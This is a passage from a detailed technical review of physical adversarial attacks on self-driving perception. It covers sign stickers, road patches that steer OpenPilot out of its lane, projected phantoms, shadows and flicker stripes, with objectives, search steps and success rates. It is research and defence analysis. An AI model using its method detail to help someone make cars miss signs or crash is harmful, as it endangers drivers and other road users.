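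Eykholt and colleagues used less conspicuous stickers in their 2018 paper. They replaced RP2's limit on the size of the change with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because their first patterns were speckled and worked badly at a distance. They filmed a stop sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of frames (146 of 230) with two stickers on it, and in 72.5% with a full-size poster over it. Indoors, both figures were about 85%. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the patterns, missed the sign with stickers in 18.9% of frames outdoors.

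Zhao and colleagues made two changes to the search to find stickers that would work from farther away. They placed the simulated sign on a pole in street scenes found online, usually beside a road, because detectors recognise a stop sign more readily where one would normally stand. They also rewarded patterns that disturbed the network's intermediate layers, to damage the features of a stop sign before they reached the output. With the camera facing the sign from 5 to 25 metres away, the realistic scenes raised the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed the sign from 31% to 53%, and adding the second change raised it to 60%.

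Averaged over four viewing angles, the hiding rate was 89% between 20 and 25 metres but 70% between 10 and 15 metres. It was also higher from the side than from straight ahead, partly because YOLO missed more unaltered signs from the side. From 60 degrees to the side and beyond 20 metres, it missed an unaltered sign in 28% of frames. From straight ahead it missed one in at most 7%, so ordinary errors explain little of the 60% rate. In road tests with a phone filming from inside a car at up to 30 km/h, the hiding rate was between 60% and 75%.

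Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to YOLO v5 and a 40 km/h speed limit sign. They blurred the simulated views and reduced their resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car. To hide the sign, they used a loss function that sums 1/(1 − P) over the ten most confident boxes covering it, where P is the confidence that a box contains an object. A box with P = 0.9 contributes 10 and a box with P = 0.5 contributes 2, so the search concentrates on the boxes most likely to reveal the sign. Creating a false sign required only one box.

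The researchers made the altered signs to the size and material specifications for real ones. In a test on a sunny day, they drove towards the signs at 20 to 30 km/h from 30 metres away, and YOLO failed to detect the signs in 96.48% of 824 frames. Two other designs left the sign detectable but changed the label YOLO gave it. One caused a wrong label in 90.48% of the frames counted, and the other caused the label "speed limit 60" in 92.87%.

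In the tests on foot, the hiding rate fell to 50% in cloudy weather for a camera facing the sign from 25 to 30 metres away. At night, reflections reduced it to below 70% between 10 and 15 metres. The hiding pattern also worked on four other detectors, which missed the sign in 71% to 98% of frames. Jia and colleagues had trained all of them on the same collection of Chinese road signs, which probably helped. They also tried two of the attacks on a 2021 production car.

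### Why the hiding rates cannot be ranked

The table puts the outdoor results side by side.

| Study | Detector | Alteration | Camera | Frames in which the detector missed the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Printed stop sign, red area changed | In a car, from about 61 m | 1,216 of 1,217, over three designs |
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | Stickers on a stop sign | From 9 m until the sign left the picture | 63.5% |
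| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v3 | Stickers on 20–25% of a stop sign | Facing the sign, 5–25 m | 60% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | Specially made speed limit sign | In a car, from 30 m | 96.48% |

Each percentage in the last three rows averages over a different stretch of road, so the drop and subsequent jump aren't a reliable trend. Eykholt and colleagues began at 9 metres, where a detector sees the sign well and hiding it is difficult. They also counted frames in which the sign was partly out of the picture, where the stickers did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues included the stretch from 20 to 25 metres, where hiding is easiest. Their figure would probably have been lower if they had filmed only from 9 metres.

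Studies also define a miss differently. The 2018 test of YOLO v2 counted a box as a detection if it scored at least 0.1, whereas Jia and colleagues required 0.25. A stop sign that scored 0.2 would therefore be a failed attack in the 2018 test and a successful one in Jia and colleagues' study. Jia and colleagues also required the detector to find the unaltered sign, while Eykholt and colleagues reported no figures for an unaltered sign. Detecting a speed limit sign from a Chinese dataset is also a different task from detecting a stop sign from a dataset of everyday objects. Only comparisons within one study are reliable, such as Zhao and colleagues' rise from 31% to 60%.

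### False signs

*Rogue Signs* (2018), an early attempt at false signs, describes altering advertisements and harmless signs so that a recognition model takes them for a chosen traffic sign. It reports success above 95% both digitally and in print. Eykholt and colleagues had more trouble fooling a detector. They stuck copies of a pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. They called these results preliminary and had spent much less time on them than on hiding real signs.

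Zhao and colleagues dealt with distance by putting one pattern inside another on a poster. YOLO v3 searches for objects at three sizes and reports a stop sign if any of these searches finds one. The search for small objects uses the fewest pixels and is the easiest to fool, so they targeted it at every distance. The whole poster is small enough to trigger this search from far away, and the centre triggers it from close up. When optimising the pattern for simulated close views, they adjusted only the centre.

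On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in more than 98% of frames at distances of 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested, and in more than 80% from straight ahead at up to 25 metres. On a sunny day, reflections made the rate fall quickly beyond 15 metres. Jia and colleagues found a similar limit with a pattern designed to make YOLO v5 detect a speed limit of 5. It worked in 60.48% of 630 frames on the road, and in the daytime tests on foot it nearly always failed beyond 25 metres.

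It is unclear whether false signs transfer to other detectors less well than hidden ones. They did in Jia and colleagues' tests, where false signs had success rates of 12% to 55% on the other detectors. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for patterns designed on YOLO v3. Outdoors, the false sign fooled three of the other detectors in about half the frames, while the hiding rates were mostly below 20%. They suggest that real stop signs are hard to hide from a detector that reports stop signs readily, and that false ones fool it easily. If so, transfer depends on how readily the target detector reports a sign, which an attacker would not know in advance.

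These posters also tend to arouse suspicion, because a pattern developed from random noise resembles nothing recognizable and looks strange beside a road. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, from November 2025, uses a text-to-image model, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to produce harmless-looking patterns that recognition systems classify as signs. It requires that people not see the target sign in the pattern, which rules out pictures that look natural only because they resemble the sign.

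### From missed frames to a moving car

In the road tests by Chen, Zhao, Jia and their colleagues, a person drove while a camera recorded, and the detector's output did not affect the car. The results are counts of frames. Eykholt and colleagues say that they tested the detector in isolation, and that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions.

The hiding rate doesn't show the order of the missed frames, which may decide whether the car stops. If the car approaches at 25 mph and photographs the sign 80 times over the last 45 metres, a hiding rate of 63.5% means the detector misses the sign in about 51 frames. If the misses fall at random, a tracker that needs three detections in a row has a better than 90% chance of registering the sign. If all 51 misses come first, the car is only about 16 metres from the sign when the detector finds it, and has to brake hard. At Jia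 and colleagues' rate, the detector would find the sign in only three frames, and the tracker would register it only if those frames were consecutive.

The measurements suggest that detectors tend to miss the sign early in the approach, which is the worse case for the car. Zhao and colleagues' stickers worked best from far away, and in the 2017 video YOLO found the sign only at close range. Zhao and colleagues also reported results for the 100 consecutive frames beyond 10 metres in which each sticker worked best. Outdoors, most of their designs hid the sign from YOLO v3 in at least 93 of those frames. But many of the clips were filmed at roughly walking pace, taking 20 to 30 seconds to cover 24 metres, so 100 frames spanned only about three metres of road. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in under half a second, or about a dozen frames. Missing the sign for that long would make a tracker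 lose it if the tracker drops objects after 5 missed frames, but not if it drops them after 40.

Whether such a gap makes a car run a stop line also depends on the car's speed, map and planner, which none of these experiments included. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running hiding attacks against the whole driving system.

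## Patches and markings on the road surface, 2019–2022

A misread stop sign changes how a car drives only if the error lasts long enough to get past the tracker and reach the planner. Lane lines affect steering more directly, because automated lane centering calculates a new steering angle from every camera frame. An attacker who can make the detected lane lines bend can therefore turn the car.

### From a picture of the road to a steering angle

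In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) divide lane centering into three steps: lane detection, lateral control and actuation. They study OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a camera device in the car.

For lane detection, the software crops each frame to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. OpenPilot's network does this 20 times a second. It also predicts a path for the car. Each of these three lines has 192 points, one for every metre ahead, and each point has an uncertainty. The software then fits a smooth curve to each line and combines the curves into one desired path, giving more weight to the lines with lower uncertainty. On a straight road with clear paint, the path runs down the middle of the lane.

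The lateral controller calculates the steering angle that will best follow this path at the car's current speed. Actuation then gradually turns the steering towards that angle. In the cars that Sato and colleagues considered, it can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. A new frame arrives every twentieth of a second, so one frame can change the steering by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller's target is 90 degrees.

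A tracker registers a sign only after several detections, but none of these lane-keeping steps requires confirmation that a line exists. OpenPilot's lane network carries over some information from the previous frame, which steadies its output, but a wrong line in the current frame still changes the current steering command.

Sato and colleagues calculate that a single bad frame moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. A run of bad frames is dangerous because the steering angle builds up. If every frame adds another 1.25 degrees in the same direction, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of the time, reaching about 12 centimetres after ten frames and about 85 centimetres after twenty, which is one second of driving. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that works in nearly every frame for about a second.

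### Stickers that led a Tesla into the wrong lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road caused a car under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to enter the lane for oncoming traffic. According to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*, the researchers used three stickers and a Tesla Model S 75. The stickers worked through the camera alone. CyberScoop also describes the test as a remote takeover of the steering, but the lab did that in a separate experiment, by breaking into the Autopilot computer and steering the car with a gamepad.

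Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers lay on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane centering is not meant to work. The test showed that Autopilot could mistake a few stickers for a lane line when there was no real one. It did not show whether stickers could override existing lines.

According to the lab's report, as quoted by Sophos, Autopilot's lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain, snow or dust. The lab mainly criticised the car for steering by camera-based lane recognition alone. It argued that a car on an open road also needs to recognise a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

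Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should always be ready to do so. The company did not consider the report eligible for a bug bounty, its reward for reporting security flaws, but InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes it praising the time, effort and skill involved. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "Solid work by Keen, as usual", the South China Morning Post reported.

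Tesla's answer is right about the driver's duty, since Autopilot requires constant supervision. Whether it also addresses the safety concern depends on how quickly the car leaves its lane and how quickly the driver notices, and the lab's public statement gives no figure for either.

### Why sensitivity to faint markings is a weakness

In 2021, *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, traced the problem to the lane detector's sensitivity. The group, which included members of Keen Lab, studied a Model S 75 running Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. They reverse-engineered the software, which let them give the network an altered camera image and read out its "lane image", a grid of confidence scores for whether each point belonged to a lane line.

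They had no access to gradients, so they tried one marking after another and scored the results:

score = total confidence in the false lane line ÷ total brightness added to the camera image

A marking scores well if it produces a strong false line while barely changing the picture, and scores zero if no false line appears. Jing and colleagues compared five search methods. The best was particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate markings moves step by step towards the best ones found so far. They described each candidate by its size and position on the road rather than by pixels, so they could reproduce the winning design on the ground.

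In one example, a person could hardly see the marking in the camera image, yet the network detected a clear lane line where it had previously detected none. The search succeeded in all five scenes that Jing and colleagues tried, with scores from 108 to 579. The two highest scores came from clean ground with no other objects in view. They then placed markings on real ground and report that these misled the car while it was steering itself.

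The researchers conclude that the network detects lines too readily and mistakes marks that a driver would ignore for a lane. Its designers have good reason to make it sensitive, because traffic wears away lane paint, and rain or low sun can hide what is left. A stricter detector would ignore more false markings but also miss more worn lane lines, so there may be no simple setting that fixes the problem.

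Jing and colleagues call their attack black-box because they did not use the network's internal weights. But they had direct access to the car's computer, which let them test many more markings than anyone could with stickers on a road. Finding an effective marking would be much harder without that access, but one that works on one car should also work on others with the same software.

In the scenes Jing and colleagues used, as in the Keen Lab test, the network had detected no lane line in the relevant place before the attack. A car on a motorway usually has two clear lines to follow, and an attacker has to make the network misread them.

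### A patch that looks like dirt

Sato and colleagues studied this harder case with OpenPilot. They assumed white-box access, which is realistic because anyone can read OpenPilot's code. They also assumed the attacker could drive along the target road beforehand and record it with the same system.

They disguised their pattern as dirt on a repaired piece of road. The patch was the colour of asphalt, and the search could only lighten it to shades of grey darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covered a lane line, they redrew the line on top so that the lane would look unchanged to a driver.

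The main difficulty was that the attack changes the car's steering, which changes how the camera sees the patch in later frames. If the patch bends the detected lane to the left, the car starts to turn left, and the next frame shows the patch from a slightly different position and angle. A pattern that worked from the centre of the lane may fail from there. Expectation over transformation, the method behind many sign attacks, averages over random views but does not follow the particular sequence of views that the attack produces.

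An attacker could in principle drive the road again after every small change to the pattern, but the search takes thousands of steps. Sato and colleagues instead calculated where the car would go and redrew the recorded frames to match:

1. Convert a recorded frame into a view from above and draw the patch at a fixed place on the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to show what the camera would see from the car's new position.
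3. Convert it back to the camera's view and run OpenPilot on it to get a steering angle.
4. Use a motion model to calculate the car's next position from its speed and steering angle, then repeat the process for the next frame.
5. After the last frame, work out how each part of the patch affected the lane detection, adjust the patch and start again from the first frame.

The motion model is the "bicycle model", which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. The car's heading changes at a rate of v·tan(a)/L, where v is the speed, a is the angle of the front wheel and L is the distance between the axles. The model needs only a few facts about the car, which carmakers publish.

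The search also needs a quantity to maximise. The obvious choice is the steering angle, but the controller finds that angle by a numerical procedure that gives no usable gradient. Sato and colleagues therefore used the slope of the desired path. Write ρₜ(d) for how far to the left the path lies at a distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) for its slope there. To push the car left, the search solves this problem:

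maximise Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(d) − λ · (visibility of the patch)

The sum covers every frame and a series of points along each path. A path straight ahead has a slope of zero, while one that drifts 1 metre left over 20 metres has an average slope of 0.05, or about 3 degrees. The controller follows the path, so a larger slope makes it steer further left. The search reverses the sign of the slope to push the car right. The weight λ has the same role as in the sign attacks.

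### Eighty recorded drives

An early version of this work, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), covered only three highway scenes, in which the car left its lane after 0.9 to 1.3 seconds. For the full study, Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips from recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right, for 80 scenarios in total.

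An attack succeeded if it moved the car far enough to reach the lane line within 2.5 seconds, a distance of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. The faintest patch succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, in an average of 0.903 seconds. Two more visible versions succeeded in all of them, in just under 0.89 seconds.

So little time is enough because a small steering error can take a car out of its lane. A car 2.1 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. At 65 mph it covers 26 metres in 0.9 seconds, so it reaches the line in that time if its heading is wrong by an average of about 1.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.75 ÷ 26. If the error grows steadily from zero, it is just over 3 degrees when the car touches the line. Over 2.5 seconds, an average error of 0.6 degrees would be enough.

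The patches were 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long. Sato and colleagues compared shorter patches with two simpler attacks on the same area of road. One used expectation over transformation on a single frame. The other drew a plain white false lane line, much like the Keen Lab stickers but longer. They tried every possible line across the area and kept the best. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

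| Attack | 12 m long | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty patch with motion model | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Pattern designed for a single frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| False white lane line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The comparison with the single-frame pattern is good evidence that the motion model helps, because both attacks used the same path-bending objective. The last row shows that on a road with proper lane lines, even a 12-metre false line almost never worked on OpenPilot. The Keen Lab markings in the 2019 test were less than 5 metres long. A few stickers may be enough on bare asphalt, but an attack on a well-marked lane probably needs to alter a much larger area.

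These results are still calculated, because Sato and colleagues drew the patches into recorded frames and computed the car's movements with the same type of motion model they had used to design the attack. To check how much this mattered, they added random errors to the car's position. The attack still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the car's path differed from the predicted one by about a metre on average, and in at least 88% from every starting position they tried across the lane.

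Sato and colleagues designed patches for three versions of OpenPilot with different networks and succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on each, but a patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. All three versions came from the same developer, so this result is weak evidence of how a patch would do against another company's system.

### Could a driver take over in time?

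The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. If the car reaches the lane line 0.9 seconds after the attack begins, a driver with average reactions can't prevent it. This seriously weakens Tesla's argument that drivers can override the system.

The handbook figure is for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that it also applies to a driver who is letting the car steer, because taking back the wheel is then a reaction to a surprise, as braking usually is. They think the true delay is longer, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner, but they did not measure this.

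A driver could also see the patch in advance and take over before reaching it. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of pictures from the driver's seat and asked at each one whether they would take control. For the two fainter patches, fewer than 15% said they would take over by 2.5 seconds before the car would leave the lane, about the same as for a clean patch with no pattern. For the most visible patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over even by one second before. The researchers had excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, and people answering an online survey may behave differently in a moving car. Still, the answers suggest most drivers would not see a dirty road repair as a reason to intervene.

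### Printed roads, a simulator and a real car

Sato and colleagues tested each part of the problem separately instead of putting a patch on a real road and letting a car drive over it.

| Test | How the attack entered the system | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Patch drawn into recorded frames | A calculated position | Car reached the lane line in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios |
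| Miniature road | Patch printed on paper at 1:12 scale | Nothing during the measurements | OpenPilot asked for 24.5° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | Patch placed in a virtual scene | A simulated car | Collision in every run |
| Toyota Camry | False lane lines injected into the software | A real car at about 28 mph | Collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

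The researchers used the miniature road to test whether the pattern still works when printed and filmed by a real camera. They measured a steering command of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees expected from the design. The command stayed above 20 degrees in all 12 lighting conditions and above 23 degrees from all 45 camera positions. But the brightest light was only 1,210 lux, about as bright as a cloudy midday, while bright sunlight is around 100 times stronger. Reflected sunlight weakened the printed false signs, so the lack of a test in full sun is an important gap.

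The simulator test was closed-loop, meaning that OpenPilot steered the car and its steering changed what the camera saw next. When the patch was on the road, the car hit a concrete barrier beside a highway at 65 mph and an oncoming truck on a local road at 45 mph, from all 18 starting positions in each scene. It stayed within 2 centimetres of its normal course without the patch. The simulated patch was 70 metres long, about twice the longest one in the recorded drives. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking and the other safety functions that usually run alongside lane centering.

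The researchers used the Camry to test whether those functions would prevent the crash. They installed OpenPilot in the car and drove it along a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the lane detector's output with false lines saved from the simulator, so the attack did not use the camera. The car hit the boxes ten times, five times with its front and five with its side.

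The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. Any warning that shares its lane detection with the steering will miss such errors. Forward collision warning sounded in five runs, but on average only 0.46 seconds before the impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attributed this to cautious settings, since according to the Camry's manual it brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. Cardboard also reflects radar poorly, and a steel barrier or a truck might have triggered the braking.

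The tests make it plausible that a printed patch could steer a car running OpenPilot out of its lane. They don't establish how often this would happen on a real road, because none of them combined a printed patch with a moving car. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph in their car and that they had no access to a private test track. They also could not test Tesla's or General Motors' systems.

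They tried five simple defences that filter the image before it reaches the network, including compression and blurring. When a filter was mild enough not to affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They consider a stored map of the lane lines more promising, though carmakers would have to keep it up to date and avoid false alarms when the map and the camera disagree slightly.

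### Why accuracy scores miss the danger

Researchers usually judge a lane detector by its accuracy on a standard set of images. This accuracy is the share of sampled points where the detected line lies within 20 pixels of the true one. Sato and Chen (2022) asked in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* whether it predicts how well a car would stay in its lane.

A lane detector's accuracy score may not reflect how well the car steers. If a detector places both lane lines 25 pixels too far out, every point counts as wrong and the accuracy is zero, but the midpoint between the lines is correct and the car stays centred. Another detector might get most of the distant points right but bend the lines just in front of the car, where errors matter most for steering. The score also gives the lines of neighbouring lanes the same weight as those of the car's own lane.

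Sato and Chen measured the driving result directly. Their measure is the largest distance between the car and the centre of its lane during one second of closed-loop driving:

deviation = the largest value of |Lₜ − Cₜ|

Here Lₜ is the car's sideways position in frame t and Cₜ is the centre of the lane. They took 100 one-second clips and calculated the car's movements with OpenPilot's controller and the bicycle model. They ran each clip with and without a dirty patch they had designed for the detector under test.

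Of the four detectors, SCNN classifies each pixel as part of a lane line or not, and UltraFast picks one point per image row for each line. PolyLaneNet outputs the formula of a curve, and LaneATT starts from straight lines and adjusts them.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Average deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Average deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
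| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet was clearly the least accurate detector, but it kept the car as close to the centre as the others did. Under attack, it allowed the smallest deviation, although it was less accurate than SCNN and about as accurate as UltraFast. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked SCNN, which let the car drift 10 centimetres further than PolyLaneNet did.

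Sato and Chen also compared accuracy with deviation across clips. Under attack, the correlation for each detector was between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy was a poor predictor of how far the car would drift. In ordinary driving it was between −0.57 and −0.65, which means that the car stayed closer to the centre in clips where detection was more accurate. Sato and Chen interpret these negative values as a sign that improving accuracy may have made driving worse, but lower deviation means better driving. Their data therefore support accuracy as a rough guide to driving in normal conditions but not under attack.

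PolyLaneNet's advantage may come from its use of a smooth curve with few adjustable numbers, which is hard to bend sharply. Earlier researchers had noted that this type of detector favours straight lines, which helps on a straight road but could be a drawback on a bend. The design is also not a dependable defence. PolyLaneNet's average deviation of 0.38 metres would still take a car over the line on a narrow local road, and the dirty patches fooled OpenPilot, another curve-fitting detector, in nearly every scenario.

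Sato and Chen propose a measure that takes less computation and needs only one frame at a time. It applies the steering error from that frame and then assumes perfect lane detection for the next few frames. Under attack, its correlation with the full measure was between 0.93 and 0.97. Part of that agreement is probably automatic, because earlier frames had already pushed the car off-centre when the researchers took each reading. The measure is still useful because developers could calculate it while training a detector, when a full driving simulation would take too long.

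Research on lane detection has since moved beyond printed patches. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to test how well lane detectors cope with misleading features of the surroundings. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) aims to mislead lane centering with shadows instead of anything stuck to the road, and states that an attack should be stealthy, practical and legal.

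## Attacks with shadow, projected light and infrared, 2020–2026

A sticker on a sign affects every passing car and stays there for a road crew or the police to find. An attacker using light can instead target one car and switch the effect off before the next arrives. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) argue in *SLAP* that this makes the attack harder to notice, because people would soon become suspicious of a stop sign that every automated car ignores. Cameras can also detect some light that people cannot see.

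The value that a camera records for a point on a sign is roughly:

pixel value = k · r · (A + B) · T

Here r is the share of light that the surface reflects, A is the daylight or street lighting that falls on it, and B is any light the attacker adds. T is the exposure time and k is the camera's gain. A sticker changes r, a projector adds B, and a shadow reduces A. A lamp can also exploit differences between a camera and the human eye, either by flickering too fast for people to notice or by emitting infrared light, which people cannot see.

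### Phantom signs and pedestrians

A projector can fool a car without any adversarial pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used "phantoms", flat pictures of real things such as pedestrians, cars or road signs. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver. *MobilBye* (2019) had described misleading a Mobileye unit with false signs projected from a drone.

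Tesla's Autopilot braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared briefly in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications about projected signs. These results are stronger evidence than most frame counts because the systems were commercial products and the attacks changed how the Tesla moved.

Accounts differ on how long the picture has to last. Nassi and colleagues state on their project page that the Tesla stopped for a sign shown for 0.125 seconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises a Wired article, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. At 20 frames a second, the longer time covers about eight frames and the shorter two or three. A driver could easily miss either, but eight frames would be more than enough for a tracker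 that needs three or four detections in a row.

Phantoms fool a detector because it recognizes the stop sign in the image but wasn't trained to check whether the sign is a solid object. Nassi and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a basic flaw in such models, not a bug that a developer could patch. They suspect that Tesla chose to brake for anything the camera detects, even if the other sensors detect nothing. Ignoring objects that only the camera detects would also be dangerous, since radar can't read a real stop sign. The researchers' proposed defense uses four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms.

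### Projecting a pattern onto a real sign

Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector for a hiding attack on stop signs. A projector can only add light, and red paint reflects mostly red, so the attacker has fewer colours to work with than a printer does. To find out which colours were possible, they shone a series of plain colours on a real sign and recorded the results with a camera. They then trained a small network, P(x, w), to predict how a sign x would look under a projected image w. This replaces the non-printability score in the sticker attacks. The search solves this problem:

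minimise the average over views t of J( t(P(x, w)) ) + λ · ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

For a detector, J is the sum of the stop-sign scores over all its boxes. The second term limits the visible change, and TV(w) smooths the pattern, as similar penalties did in the sticker attacks.

The attack depends heavily on ambient light. The projector could add about 800 lux of white light to the sign, so with 120 lux of ambient light, a fully lit area receives 920 lux and an unlit area 120, a ratio of 7.7. The table gives this ratio at three light levels, with the share of indoor video frames in which each model missed the sign. The camera was 1 to 12 metres away, and the researchers had white-box access. The two classifiers are the ones that the RP2 researchers attacked with stickers.

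| Ambient light | Ratio of lit to unlit area | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | US sign classifier | German sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

In direct sunlight of 100,000 lux, the same projector would brighten the sign by less than 1%. Lovisotto and colleagues expect the attack to work in daytime only when light is below about 400 lux, as it is near sunrise or sunset or under dark cloud. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was the most resistant to the attack. It sometimes recognised the sign by its octagonal outline alone, which a projection doesn't change.

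They also drove a car towards the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, at 10 to 15 km/h and with the headlamps on. From 18 to 7 metres away, both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. They had designed the projections indoors, so an attacker could prepare them in advance for different light levels.

The projections transferred well between the detectors in dim light. At 120 lux, one designed for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 98.7% of frames, but at 300 lux the rate fell to 32%. The projection never fooled the German sign classifier.

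### Shadows

A shadow blocks direct light but not the light scattered by the sky, so the attacker controls the shape and position of a dark area but not its colour. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) reports that a black-box shadow attack fooled traffic-sign classifiers in 98.23% of cases on a US test set and 90.47% on a German one. In real-world tests with a moving camera, shadows fooled the classifiers more than 95% of the time.

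Shadow attacks need strong light, which makes projections fail. But the sun moves, so the shadow of a fixed object will drift across the sign and off it. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, also point out that a driver may notice a shadow that doesn't fit its surroundings. This seems less of a problem for shadows than for bright projections, because most drivers see shadows on signs every day.

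### Flicker that becomes stripes

Most car cameras have a "rolling shutter", which means that they record an image row by row from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers during this process, some rows receive more of its light than others, and the image shows stripes. People see only a steady glow, because they can't perceive flicker above roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect in an attack called GhostStripe. For the pixel in column u and row v, in each colour:

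I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_att(u, v) · g(v)

I_amb is the image without the attacker's lamp, and I_att is what the lamp adds at full brightness. The factor g(v) is the lamp's average relative brightness while the camera exposes row v. The attacker searches for a flicker pattern whose stripes make the classifier give the wrong label.

Stripes are sharp only if the exposure is short. The test camera started a new row every 30 microseconds, and a 75-centimetre stop sign 20 metres away covers about 150 rows, so the camera takes 4.5 milliseconds to scan it. With a 1-millisecond exposure, the top and bottom rows receive light at different times, and about four distinct stripes fit on the sign. With a 4-millisecond exposure, most rows' exposures largely overlap and the stripes blur together. In the lab, the attack worked well at 1 millisecond but never produced the chosen label at 4 milliseconds.

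A moving car adds two difficulties. The stripes drift through the image unless the flicker repeats at exactly the camera's frame rate, and the sign grows and shifts in the frame as the car approaches. GhostStripe matches the frame rate to keep the stripes still and uses a roadside sensor to follow the car. The basic version can't control where the stripes fall on the sign, so the attacker doesn't know which wrong label will result. A second version can choose the label, but it needs a sensor on the car's own camera cable to detect when each frame starts. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest garage could install one. Anyone with that much access to a car could probably find easier ways to sabotage it, so the basic version is the more realistic threat.

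The outdoor tests of both versions used a stop sign in daytime, under partly cloudy skies. A car fitted with a camera model from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system drove towards the sign at about 10 km/h, from 32 metres away to 10 metres. The paper's headline success rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs. On average, the basic version caused a wrong label in 81.5% of frames with white-box access and 73.4% with black-box access. Only about half the frames showed the same wrong label. The second version produced its chosen label, "priority road", in about 83% of frames with either kind of access.

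GhostStripe became more effective as the car got closer, whereas stickers that hide signs have tended to work best from far away. GhostStripe's second version produced the chosen label in 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view, but in more than 80% within 25 metres. This is worse for the car, which can't rely on a correct reading at close range to replace its earlier mistakes. Speed made no noticeable difference up to 30 km/h.

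The attack has to suit the particular camera and can affect only one car at a time. Strong sunlight overpowers the lamp. A "yield" sign was harder to disguise, perhaps because of its triangular shape, and the basic black-box version of the attack never fooled the classifier on that sign. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the wrong labels would cause an accident. They knew of no public driving software that acted on signs read from the camera.

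### Infrared light

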